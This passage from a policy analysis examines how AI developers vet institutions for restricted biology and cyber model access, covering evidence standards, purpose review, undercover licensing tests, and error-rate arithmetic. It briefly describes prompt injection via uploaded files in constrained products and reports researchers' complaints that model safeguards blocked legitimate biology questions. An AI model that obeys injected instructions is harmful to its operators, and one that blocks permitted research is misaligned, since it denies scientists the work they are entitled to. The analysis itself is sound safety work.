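
- Staff must use accounts on the company's domain. If they used personal email accounts, the company might be unable to lock them out when they left.
- They must use devices that the organization controls. Malware on a home computer can copy the token that keeps a user logged in, which lets the attacker skip the login entirely.
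- The institution must control outbound network traffic. This makes it harder for malware to send stolen data out, and could also stop a test exploit from reaching a system that nobody meant to attack.
- Staff must pass background checks.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic adds single sign-on, which lets an administrator cut off a person's access to many services at once, and malware protection on managed devices.

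These are sensible controls, and a competent security firm should already have most of them. It is hard to justify requiring less for access to dangerous biology, since a stolen account at a vaccine company could be at least as dangerous as one at a security firm. OpenAI asks Rosalind customers to protect their systems against account compromise, but its published principles don't specify a type of login or how long keys can last.

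### Three grades of evidence

A requirement is only as good as the evidence that an institution meets it. The weakest evidence is an attestation, a statement that the institution signs and the developer may or may not check. A document that the reviewer can confirm with its issuer is better, because a dishonest institution would have to deceive the issuer or forge something that a phone call could expose. The strongest evidence is an inspection, in which the developer or someone it trusts examines the control itself.

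The table sorts the main published requirements by grade, and includes some from outside AI for comparison.

| Requirement | Who asks for it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct reporting, insider risk controls, named lead | OpenAI, for biology access | Attestation |
| Access only for a defined need, prompt revocation | OpenAI, for GPT-Rosalind | Attestation |
| Secure login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | Anthropic, for Red Team Access | Attestation |
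| Statement that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research | US government, for federal grants | Attestation, with possible random audits |
| Security certificate or audit report | Anthropic, as one option for in-house red teams | Document |
| Listing in a professional registry | Anthropic, as one option for testing firms | Document |
| Redacted test report | Anthropic, as one option for several kinds of red team | Document, though often the applicant's own |
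| Registered biosafety committee | NIH, for institutions it funds | Document |
| Biosafety officer's signed approval | DNA suppliers, often, for high-risk orders | Document |
| API keys that expire within seven days | Anthropic, for Defense Access through its console | Inspection by software |
| Effective screening of DNA orders | US government, for suppliers to federal grantees | Inspection by testing |

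Apart from the identity checks, OpenAI's published requirements for biology are nearly all attestations. The company reserves the right to request more documents, and it may do so often. But in its published forms, it doesn't ask for a biosafety certificate, a committee's approval or an inspection.

Attestations have some value. Under OpenAI's terms, a false statement is a material breach of contract, and an honest institution without an insider risk lead may appoint one before signing. Attestations work better when someone might check them. The US government's review body may audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their work is not potentially dangerous. If it audited the full 25% at random, a scientist who lied in four successive years would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once. Scientists who lie can lose their current funding and go up to five years without federal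 life-science money. A developer could copy this by auditing a small random sample of its customers.

Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for much better evidence of who they are and what they do. A company with its own red team can show a certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether security controls worked over several months. A testing firm can cite its accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or its membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Anthropic can look these up without relying on the applicant.

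Some of the alternatives are much weaker. An in-house team can use the cybersecurity section of its company's annual report, which the company wrote itself. A testing firm can qualify for consideration with one recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The credit shows that someone at the firm is good at finding vulnerabilities, but many criminals also have that skill. Small firms without such proof need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a redacted document or client reference. A patient attacker could probably arrange the first two. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, so much depends on how skeptical the reviewer is.

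Even in the Red Team tier, the documents mostly concern the firm's competence and general security. Anthropic's published instructions ask applicants only to attest that the people using Claude have passed background checks and work on controlled devices. Anthropic can check key expiry itself because it runs the console, and a workspace that doesn't meet the rule stays inactive. This kind of check takes almost no effort per customer, and developers should probably use it wherever their own systems can verify the control.

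Certificates also cost money, so requiring them can exclude good laboratories in poorer countries, much as a strict committee requirement would. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a human reviewer to judge what applicants provide, in addition to automated checks.

Still, better evidence is available in biology. When a customer orders DNA that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, suppliers often ask for documents about the institution and signed approval from its biosafety officers. Carter and Butchello note that this goes beyond the checks in their own framework, even for the riskiest AI tools, and reason that the tools provide only information, not physical materials. That argument is fair for an obscure protein model but weaker for a general model that can also help someone fix a failed experiment. A developer could ask for the same signed approval and call the biosafety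 officer on the institution's public number.

The US government is moving from relying on DNA suppliers' attestations to inspecting the suppliers. In NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Severance and Jordan describe a November 2026 policy under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify screening software and run simulated attacks on suppliers. Federally funded scientists will have to buy from suppliers that meet the standard, a requirement that takes full effect in October 2027. The policy doesn't cover private buyers, but it shows that a government can test whether a safeguard works. No AI developer has published a comparable test of its customers' controls.

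### Institutions with no laboratory

Most biosafety evidence is about rooms, materials and procedures, so a group that works only on computers may have none to show. For example, six computational biologists might design proteins in a rented office and pay a contract laboratory to make them. Their office would have no biosafety level, and they might have no biosafety committee, biosafety officer or pathogen inventory. They could still be the customers who would benefit most from a powerful biology model.

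The official rules don't help much with purely computational work. The US policy on high-risk research does not prohibit such work unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. NIH's draft policy covers research in laboratory settings. In its guidance for funders, NTI first asks whether a project is entirely computational. If it is, NTI refers the funder to other guidelines because its own are "still under development". NTI is also preparing a separate framework for AI-enabled design that leads to physical products. The White House has so far chosen to monitor the field through a group of agencies instead of barring funding for AI-based biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*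 (2026).

A reviewer who relies on laboratory evidence can make two opposite mistakes. They might refuse the six biologists for lacking a certificate that was never meant for them, or approve a university's computer science department because the university has a level 3 laboratory across campus. The university's biosafety committee may never see the department's work, since nobody in the department handles biological material.

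For such groups, the reviewer has to adapt the checklist, for example by replacing the pathogen inventory with a list of where the group stores sensitive designs and who can open them. Review before publication and all the controls on logins, devices and insiders still make sense. The reviewer can also ask which laboratory will make the designs and whether its committee has agreed to examine them. That would add outside scrutiny, but only after the model had helped produce the design, and a group that wanted to misuse a design would not send it to a careful laboratory.

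## Judging the intended use

An institution can be genuine and well run and still ask for something it shouldn't have. It may want a more dangerous capability than its work requires, or plan a project whose results would be harmful if anyone else obtained them. A reviewer therefore has to judge the intended use separately from the institution. This is probably the hardest part of vetting, because most of the evidence comes from the applicant and concerns work that nobody has done yet.

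Confirming that a user is a scientist doesn't settle whether to help them, because real scientists can also have worrying projects. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic published in September on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development.

### Five questions about purpose

A reviewer can get fairly far with five questions:

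- Does the purpose fit the institution's mission?
- Does the work need the restricted capability?
- Could a lower tier do the job?
- Who will receive the output?
- How dangerous would the result be if someone published or stole it?

OpenAI requires organizations that want its mainline models for biology to have a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". This is easy to check, since a reviewer can compare the application with the institution's website, publications and grants. It should catch a marketing agency that wants help with virology. But an attacker who sets up a front company will presumably choose a mission that fits, so a match is only weak evidence of good intent. Honest institutions also change direction, as when a maker of diagnostic tests starts work on a vaccine during an outbreak, so a reviewer who finds a mismatch has good reason to ask for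 an explanation.

The developer can ask applicants for examples of requests that the public model blocked. Anthropic invites teams to apply to its verification programs if its safeguards affect their legitimate work, so an applicant should be able to list some. If the developer has kept records, it can confirm the blocks. The list also shows what the team actually does, unlike a general statement about "accelerating discovery." Some scientists will have no examples because they expected to be blocked and never tried, but they could write down what they would have asked.

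The third question follows from the second but is easy to skip, because an applicant who qualifies for a high tier has no reason to ask for a lower one. Anthropic asks applicants to its top cyber tier what they cannot do in the tier below. Other programs could ask this of everyone who applies above the lowest tier.

To answer the last question, the reviewer should imagine the project's output posted on a public website. For most projects this would do no serious harm, and the reviewer can move on. If the output would be dangerous there, a good purpose is not enough, because someone who stole the output would not share that purpose. This question depends less than the others on the applicant's honesty, since a reviewer who believes the whole application can still conclude that the output is too dangerous to produce.

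### Lists of approved uses

OpenAI's list of approved biology uses ranges from vaccine development to regulatory work. OpenAI says these uses "may include" the listed items, so the list is not exhaustive. The list also describes whole fields. "Medical-countermeasure development", for instance, could cover both summarizing old drug trials and working out how a pathogen might evade a new drug.

OpenAI allows only the activities described in the approved application, so the customer's own description sets the limits on use. An application that just says "vaccine research" permits almost anything a vaccine company might do. Details such as the virus, the team and the intended product give supervisors something to compare the customer's behavior with after approval. Reviewers should probably send vague applications back even when they have no suspicions.

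OpenAI also requires the institution to have authorized the work, which rules out a postdoc's private side project. The customer must tell OpenAI if anything important in its application changes. These rules are useful, but they rely on attestation, the weakest grade of evidence.

Reviewers can judge purpose more clearly in cybersecurity, by checking whether the owner of a system has agreed to the attack. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody owns influenza and so nobody can give a scientist permission to study how to make it worse. Biology reviewers must rely on less direct signs, such as a biosafety committee's approval.

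### Research grants and exemptions

Anthropic also judges purpose in its AI for Science program, which offers academic and nonprofit researchers up to $20,000 of free credits over six months. It assesses the research's scientific merit, potential impact and technical feasibility, and screens it for biosecurity risks to ensure that it "could not enable harmful applications". Taken literally, that standard would exclude a good deal of vaccine research, so Anthropic's staff presumably treat it as a question of degree.

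Little depends on this screening. A researcher who fails it can buy the same access, because the program covers only standard models and gives no exemption from the company's usage policy.

In a later round of grants, in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered up to $50,000 of credits to projects on rare genetic diseases. The suggested projects include finding links between diseases that share a gene and drafting documents for drug regulators. Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions", but it did not publish the criteria.

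Rare disease research seems like a good field in which to try lighter vetting. Most of the work concerns human genes and patient records, so a typical project would be of little use to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Gene therapy is a partial exception, since it often uses viruses to deliver the treatment. If a developer can find more fields like rare disease, it could relax its safeguards for many scientists without examining each of them as closely as it would a virologist. It would still have to check that their projects belonged to the fields they claimed.

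### Biodefense as a purpose

OpenAI has a separate program for defense against biological threats. The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API for work such as modeling epidemics, detecting outbreaks, developing medical countermeasures and planning non-drug measures. According to OpenAI, one of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does.

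OpenAI has given some US government and allied partners with approved public health and biodefense missions access to GPT-Rosalind. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help scientists choose and test countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model in a protein-engineering platform for therapeutics, countermeasures and "emerging biothreat characterization".

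The word "defensive" covers work with very different risks. Forecasting how many hospital beds a city will need is among the safest work in biology. Characterizing a threat means finding out how dangerous it is, which might produce the same information that a weapons program would seek. There is no sign that the Johns Hopkins project does this, and a laboratory of that kind is a natural place for sensitive work. But a reviewer should give much more weight to what a project will produce than to whether its purpose is defensive.

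Applicants have to explain the problem, why AI is useful for it, what they will build and what success would look like. Separate parts of the form cover responsible use, biosecurity and access controls. Each answer can have at most 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words. That is plenty for an epidemic model, but OpenAI would need to ask follow-up questions about a project involving dangerous pathogens.

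OpenAI also wants participants to share findings early and gives priority to applications with a clear plan for distributing the results. This openness makes sense when a company provides access for free, and most public health work benefits from it. But it conflicts with the need to consider what happens if a result is published. The makers of a DNA screening tool should tell other defenders which sequences it misses, but they should not post the list online. OpenAI could ask applicants which results they plan to withhold and who would decide.

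### Internal use and service to outside customers

Judging who will receive the output is easiest when it stays with the applicant's own staff. This is the rule for GPT-Rosalind and the default for Anthropic's cyber tiers. When a firm also applies to serve clients, Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what the clients receive.

Serving customers without approval is a reason for removal from the program. A firm that already sells an ordinary product built on Claude can keep selling it, but has to run customer traffic in a separate workspace without the extra permissions.

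Anthropic accepts two arrangements, which it calls managed services, where the firm's staff operate the model, and constrained products, where customers cannot direct the model. Constrained products are limited to Defense Access, and the developer must be able to retain the data. Anthropic says products that let customers prompt the model are "not yet available" and gives no reason.

The likely reason is that customers who can type prompts are effectively unvetted users, a problem that OpenAI's internal-use rule avoids. In a managed service, a vetted employee reads each request and can refuse it. In a constrained product, the software largely determines what the model does. A product with an open text box has neither protection, so the firm selling it would have to vet its own customers, and Anthropic would be relying on that firm's judgments.

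Another of Anthropic's rules fits this explanation. Customers of some outside platforms that run on Claude can get Defense or Red Team Access there, but they must apply to Anthropic themselves through a link the platform provides. So Anthropic seems to be concerned about unvetted users rather than other companies' software.

A constrained product is not completely safe either. Suppose customers can't type a prompt but can upload suspicious files and get back a report. The model still reads the files, and an attacker could hide instructions in one, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside test of such attacks, which is encouraging, but some could still succeed. A reviewer should ask what the product does with text that a customer controls.

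These rules mainly limit who can access the model and do less to control where its results go. A drug company that uses the model only internally may still send a design to a contract laboratory, a university partner and a patent office. The reviewer should ask for a list of such recipients, especially in biology, where small companies often pay others to make what they design.

### Three requests from one vaccine company

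Suppose a company with 40 employees that develops vaccines against a respiratory virus has passed the identity, biosafety and security checks. It asks for help reviewing the scientific literature, designing antigens (the parts of a pathogen that a vaccine teaches the immune system to recognize), and predicting which mutations would let the virus escape immunity.

The three requests should get different answers, even though they all fit the company's mission and could come from the same scientist in the same week. The table uses the existing tiers, including the two kinds of grant that Anthropic reportedly offers in the life sciences.

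| Request | Decision | Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | No special access for now | Public models; OpenAI's lowest vetted biology tier if those block the work | Examples of blocked requests before any upgrade |
| Antigen design | Approve | Anthropic's standard grant, or Rosalind Discovery, with Research only if Discovery proves insufficient | Named design team; one virus; internal use; list of outside recipients |
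| Predicting escape mutations | Refuse as written and offer a narrower project | Anthropic's high-risk grant, or Rosalind Research | Known variants only; three named scientists; committee approval; separate storage; review before publication |

The literature review fails the test of need. It uses published papers, and a leaked summary would rarely matter. Anthropic's public Fable model passes questions about life-science research to an Opus model, which should summarize papers well. All 40 employees can therefore do this work with ordinary accounts. If the safeguards block papers about the virus itself, the company can come back with examples.

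Antigen design passes the test. The company wants something that provokes an immune response without causing disease, so a stolen design would mostly help a competitor. A stronger model might also help substantially. Nearly 50% of Mythos 5.1's designs worked across 12 targets on the related task of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, while Anthropic puts the typical rate today at 10–15%. Perhaps eight of the company's scientists do this kind of work, and the other 32 employees don't need access. A live vaccine would call for closer review, because the product would itself be a living virus.

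The third request is difficult because the purpose is good. A vaccine that fails against the next variant may waste years of work, so the company has reason to look ahead. But the result would be a list of changes that help a virus get past the immunity people already have. An attacker could use that list as well as the company could. Weakening immunity or a vaccine is also one of the seven outcomes singled out in the US government's 2026 policy on high-risk research. A company of 40 people would have trouble protecting such a list from a state intelligence service.

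The narrower project would compare the company's candidate vaccines with variants that health agencies have reported. This would answer much of the commercial question and reveal little that an attacker couldn't already find out. If it weren't enough, a public institute with better security could make the predictions and tell the company only whether its vaccine was likely to remain effective.

Some reviewers would approve the original request. They might argue that these mutations will arise naturally anyway, and that published models already make similar predictions. The second point is fair, but it also weakens the company's case, because the company can use the published models if they are good enough. If the restricted model is much better, its predictions are also more dangerous.

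The refusal would be hard to enforce perfectly. A scientist who designs antigens needs to know which parts of a virus tend to change, and a classifier may be unable to distinguish that work from escape prediction. Enforcement would have to rely partly on the company's agreement to the limits and on monitoring.

### Undercover tests of radioactive material licensing

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has tested whether reviewers notice an invented purpose in applications to buy radioactive material. Builders use such material in gauges that measure soil, for example, but a terrorist could scatter it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Buyers therefore need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that does its own licensing.

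In the first test, which GAO described in *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators invented a company, and the NRC gave it a license within 28 days. The investigators hardly had to leave their office, and found most of the information they needed for the application on the NRC's website. They then altered the license to remove the limit on how much radioactive material the company could buy and sent it to two suppliers, which both quoted prices and agreed to ship. The total amount would have reached category 3 on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale, which means it could be dangerous if left unsecured.

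GAO also applied to a state regulator. The investigators withdrew the application when the examiners said they would visit the company's office before deciding, because the company had no office.

The NRC suspended its licensing program after the test and then tightened its checks, in part by sending staff to visit applicants they didn't know. GAO tried again with three invented companies and reported the results in 2016. This time it rented premises for the companies but left them empty. Regulators turned down two of the companies but licensed the third after accepting assurances about what it would do once it had its license. The investigators then got suppliers to agree to several category 3 purchases that added up to category 2, a more dangerous quantity.

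In *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO reported that investigators had forged licenses instead of applying for them, and that two suppliers had sold them category 3 quantities of radioactive material. The investigators paid, then refused the deliveries so that the material went back. At the time, only sellers of larger quantities had to confirm a buyer's license with the regulator. GAO recommended that the NRC close this gap.

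GAO made only five license applications in the first two tests, and two succeeded. That is too few to establish how often reviewers fail, but the results suggest that it helps to look directly at the applicant's existing work. The regulators did badly when they relied on paperwork or on promises about the future, and AI developers rely on both. A developer can't visit every applicant, but it could have a biologist spend half an hour on a video call with the lead scientist, asking to see existing data and to hear what went wrong in the last experiment. An impostor would find that much harder than filling in a form.

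The tests also show that small permissions can add up. An applicant who gets modest access for three purposes, or from three developers, may be able to combine the results into something no reviewer would have approved.

### Customer screening in DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because they also serve thousands of scientists and want to ship quickly. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

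The organization that ordered the DNA did no laboratory biology. A supplier that had asked what the organization did and why it needed the DNA would have had a good reason to hold the order, but nearly all the suppliers sent it.

This result is less clear evidence about reviewers than GAO's. The organization was real, so a check that it existed would have found nothing wrong. Suppliers also tend to investigate a buyer's purpose only when their software flags the order, so the 36 companies may never have asked for an explanation, rather than being fooled by one. This is a reason for AI developers to examine purpose before granting access, and not only when a classifier flags something.

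The US government has since moved towards stricter rules. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The November 2026 policy adds government tests of the suppliers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable audit of its access program, though both test their software. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organizations to attack its cybersecurity safeguards and had Gray Swan run automated tests. Nobody has reported similar tests of the people who review applications, so outsiders can't tell how often an invented vaccine company would be approved. An undercover audit of identity checks could also test this step by submitting several applications from the same fictitious company, each with a different purpose, including one that doesn't fit its mission and one that is plainly too dangerous.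 If reviewers approved them all at about the same rate, the questions about purpose would add very little to the vetting.

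## Approving, refusing and the cost of mistakes

Once a reviewer has finished the checks, the developer can approve the application, approve it at a lower tier, ask for more information, or refuse.

A reviewer should probably ask for more information or offer a lower tier of access more often than refuse outright. Most applications that look odd come from honest people who described their work badly, and a request for more information lets them fix that. A lower tier suits an institution that seems trustworthy but has not shown that it needs the more dangerous capability.

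### What applicants hear, and when

Anthropic emails each cybersecurity applicant a decision or a request for more information. It aims to respond within two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, which has a backlog, and about one week when an approved security firm wants to offer clients a service or product. After approval, an administrator still has to assign access to particular people on most products, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

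Some applicants who fail and have to wait seven days to reapply have probably made only a clerical mistake, since Anthropic advises people to check that they used the right account and chose correctly between business and individual verification.

OpenAI's practice varies by program. It tells GPT-Rosalind applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice. OpenAI says its biodefense program receives too many applications to give detailed feedback, but applicants can submit a revised proposal. In Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, people who fail the identity check can try again only if the verification system offers another attempt.

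One security researcher reported on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that they had passed Persona's identity check but OpenAI's site still turned down their application. Support replied that the program allowed no retries or appeals. By the researcher's account, Anthropic's program had verified them instantly, and OpenAI had approved a coworker on the same team after a few tries on different devices. If this is accurate, the outcome depended more on software than on how trustworthy either person was.

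The site told the researcher that "your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". A user who lost approved access in August reported the same message in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Because the message doesn't specify which problem occurred, the applicant can't tell whether to take a better photo of a passport or give up. OpenAI could tell applicants which problem they have without telling a forger which feature of a document failed.

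### An illustrative calculation

Developers have not published how often they refuse applicants or how often they are wrong. The following inputs are therefore assumptions, and their only purpose is to show how the different mistakes compare:

- 10,000 institutions apply, and 5 of them are malicious.
- Review catches 90% of the malicious applicants.
- Review wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.
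- Each approved institution has 20 users.
- One user in every 100,000 is malicious, even at honest institutions.

On these assumptions, the developer refuses about 500 honest applicants and an average of 4.5 malicious ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those refused are malicious. It approves an average of 0.5 malicious applicants, with a 41% chance of approving at least one.

The developer approves roughly 9,500 institutions, which have about 190,000 users in total. About two of those users are malicious, so more malicious people get access through honest institutions than through mistakes in the review.

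The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Honest applicants refused | Share of refusals that hit a malicious applicant | Malicious applicants approved | Malicious users at approved institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 malicious applicants | 498 | 8.3% | 5 | 1.9 |
| Review catches 50% | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Review catches 99% | 500 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 1.9 |
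| Review wrongly refuses 1% | 100 | 4.3% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 users per institution | 500 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 malicious user per million | 500 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 malicious users per 100,000 | 500 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 19 |

In every row, nearly all the applicants refused are honest. With a 5% rate of wrongful refusals, most of those refused would still be honest until malicious applicants made up more than 5% of the pool.

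The same problem arises whenever someone screens a large group for something very rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical lie detector test given to 10,000 employees of national security agencies, 10 of whom are spies. Even if the test were more accurate than real polygraphs, between 95% and 99.5% of the people who failed it would be innocent. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. The share of guilty people in the group mattered far more than the test's accuracy or how strictly the examiner read it.

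The comparison between malicious applicants and malicious users is much less robust. It reverses if there are 50 malicious applicants, if review catches only half of them, or if only one user in a million is malicious. The share of users who are malicious is also the hardest input to estimate. The National Research Council mentions one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, but that excludes any spies the FBI didn't catch, and the FBI screens its agents more closely than most universities screen their staff.

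Better review of institutions barely changes the number of malicious users inside them. Raising the review's catch rate from 90% to 99% would be expensive and still leave about two such users in place. Reducing the number of users per institution would help more. However, a malicious institution is probably more dangerous than a malicious employee, because there are no honest colleagues inside it who might notice.

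### What to do about wrongful refusals

In the base case, the developer turns away about 111 honest applicants for each malicious one it stops. Whether it should refuse fewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrongful refusal delays a project by a few months and a wrongful approval could lead to an epidemic, that ratio is a good trade. It looks much worse for malware analysis, where a criminal who gets access gains less and each honest applicant may be defending a company under attack.

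The 5% rate may also be too high. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program denied 18 people access to dangerous pathogens and had 8,902 active security risk assessments. These figures suggest that a serious vetting program can refuse very few people, although they don't give an exact refusal rate, because the active assessments presumably include people approved in earlier years. They also don't show how many people the program should have refused.

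Letting people reapply helps many honest applicants but also lets in more malicious ones. If everyone who fails can try once more, and the second review is independent of the first, the number of honest applicants shut out falls from 500 to 25, while the expected number of malicious applicants who get in rises from 0.5 to 0.95. With unlimited attempts, a malicious applicant who tried seven times would have about a 52% chance of getting in. Both effects would be smaller in practice because real reviews are not independent. A reviewer can read the earlier application, and a laboratory that lacks a certificate this week will probably still lack it next week. A developer could keep most of the benefit by requiring new evidence for a second attempt and having a more experienced reviewer assess it.

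A developer could also review each application a second time before refusing it. If a specialist spent two hours on each of the roughly 500 applications that were about to fail, the reviews would take one person about 1,000 hours, or six months. That seems like a small amount of work for a company of Anthropic's or OpenAI's size.

Developers should also be careful about sharing refusals with each other. Nearly all refusals go to honest applicants, so a shared list of refused institutions would mostly damage the reputations of small laboratories with poor paperwork. A list of institutions that had broken the rules would be much more informative.

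### Who cannot get in

The calculation leaves out people who never apply because no program would accept them. In biology, these include independent researchers and, in practice, many scientists whose universities won't sign an agreement.

Several researchers have complained on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan described paying for a personal account because the university had no institutional one. OpenAI's safeguards had blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States asked why individuals couldn't apply, and proposed a yearly check of their background, transcripts and publications. Another researcher argued that the restrictions are particularly hard on scientists in Brazil and other countries that already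 have less access to computing and laboratory supplies. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, the user csernab had the impression that trusted access was available only in the United States or was hard for individuals to get.

These complaints show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because scientists whose applications went smoothly have little reason to post.

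The formal barrier is lower than some of the complaints suggest. OpenAI's form for the lowest biology tier is open to organizations that don't yet have an account, and its standard services agreement covers those without a signed contract. It is harder to meet the requirement that the applicant have authority to sign for the whole institution. By signing, the applicant commits the institution to having insider risk controls and to covering OpenAI's costs if outsiders bring claims over use of the institution's access that breaks the terms. An independent researcher has no institution to sign for. The virologist in Taiwan can't make these commitments personally, and a university's lawyers may not want to spend weeks on them for one laboratory.

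Institutions outside the United States have also had to wait. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to American enterprise customers from its launch in April 2026 until September, a long time at the current pace of AI progress. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries may turn to Chinese models if they see that the United States can cut them off from American ones, as it briefly did in June. American developers would then be unable to vet those users or see what they were doing.

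### The remedies and their gaps

Both companies have created routes for people who don't fit the usual enterprise customer.

| Route | Who can apply | What they get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Rosalind Academic Plan | Labs at US universities | GPT-Rosalind, with some free seats | API access; labs abroad |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and smaller company teams | Free GPT-Rosalind API use | Research with no biodefense purpose |
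| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Published faculty and postdocs in supported countries | Three free seats for up to a year | Restricted biology |
| Anthropic: team plan for scientists | Heads of academic or nonprofit labs | Free seats, or $15 a month for higher limits, for a year | Restricted biology |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Includes individuals | Mythos for defensive security work | Penetration testing and exploit development |
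| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Includes individuals | Fewer refusals on some models | The newest models; offensive testing |

The academic plan helps small laboratories most directly, because a lab can apply even if its university has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI. But OpenAI warns that its enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically apply to the plan, which could be a problem for a lab that works with patient records. CFOtech reported that qualified organizations without an enterprise account could use GPT-Rosalind in a workspace that OpenAI manages. This should help small companies, though they still have to pass the review.

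The two largest offers mostly give scientists more access to the ordinary models. OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 researchers and said that the benefits of AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". Students can't apply, but they can join a workspace by invitation. Anthropic opened 10,000 seats to scientists around the world, but said that those in biology and chemistry would for now have to use its Opus models. Both programs are generous and will help many people write code and analyze data, but they don't help a virologist whose questions the safeguards block.

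Independent security researchers are better off than independent biologists, because both OpenAI and Anthropic accept them. To get Daybreak Blue, the lower of the two tiers in OpenAI's Daybreak program, an individual needs a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. But Blue doesn't relax the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. That requires Daybreak Red, which is open only to organizations. Anthropic includes its strongest public models in the tier that individuals can get, so the two companies apparently judge independent security researchers differently.

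A reasonable argument for treating biology more strictly is that a scientist who works alone has no biosafety committee and no colleagues to notice a dangerous plan. But that argument is much stronger for growing viruses than for analyzing genetic data. Developers could let individuals apply for a closely monitored tier like Rosalind Discovery, with checks like those the doctoral student proposed.

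### Whether vetting favors large firms

Critics also argue that vetting gives established companies an advantage over smaller rivals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos. Large companies are usually better at lobbying. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) observed that the first group in Anthropic's Project Glasswing consisted mostly of large American firms, and that restricting access divides organizations into haves and have-nots. A security company with a restricted model might find flaws that its competitors can't, and win their customers for that reason alone. Developers also earn money from approvals, which gives them an incentive to keep their largest customers happy.

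The usual reply is that large firms can show controls that others lack. A bank's security department probably has company-owned laptops, background checks and an outside audit, while a three-person laboratory might share a single login. The largest software makers also have a special claim to early access because a fix to a popular browser protects everyone who uses it. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, calls it sensible to concentrate early access on such companies so that they can patch their products before attackers catch up.

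The reply is right that controls matter, but large firms also have more people to control. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, as assumed earlier, a company with 5,000 users has about a 5% chance of including at least one, while a laboratory with five users has a 0.005% chance. The company therefore needs much better controls to be equally safe. A developer that compares only the two institutions' certificates will miss this. It could instead ask a small laboratory for a few inexpensive controls, such as security keys and separate accounts, and cap its number of users.

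Approval would not be enough for some organizations. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that many hospitals, utilities and port authorities have underinvested in security for years and lack the staff to supervise a new tool. They suggest prioritizing companies that already protect many customers, such as managed security providers. Anthropic allows this if the provider's own staff operate the model. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't cover work for customers, so providers have to go through a separate partner program. OpenAI also invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidized use through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but this doesn't solve the staff shortage.

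Large providers may also be poor at protecting unusual software. According to Schneier on Security, Mythos is probably least able to find flaws in systems unlike those it was trained on, including industrial controls, medical device firmware and regional banking software. Finding those flaws will likely take someone who knows the systems well. That person may work for a small manufacturer that has never needed a security certificate, and an AI developer that wants the flaws fixed would need a way to approve them.

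## Supervising an institution after approval

A developer approves an institution based on its current staff, projects and security controls, all of which change. If 15% of a 75-person red team leaves each year, the institution has to remove about 11 people's access and check their replacements. A project on one virus can turn into a project on another, and a thief can steal a login from someone who passed every check. The developer therefore has to keep supervising the institution, and it needs the institution's help because the developer can see requests but usually knows little about the people who send them.

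### Turning on access for particular people

After approval, an institution first has to decide which of its people get access. OpenAI tells the owners of Enterprise workspaces to leave GPT-Rosalind off for the default member role, create a separate role with the model turned on, and assign that role to a group of approved users. A new employee then has no access until someone adds them to the group. GPT-6 Rosalind Research is also off by default during its initial two-week preview, which gives administrators time to decide who should have it.

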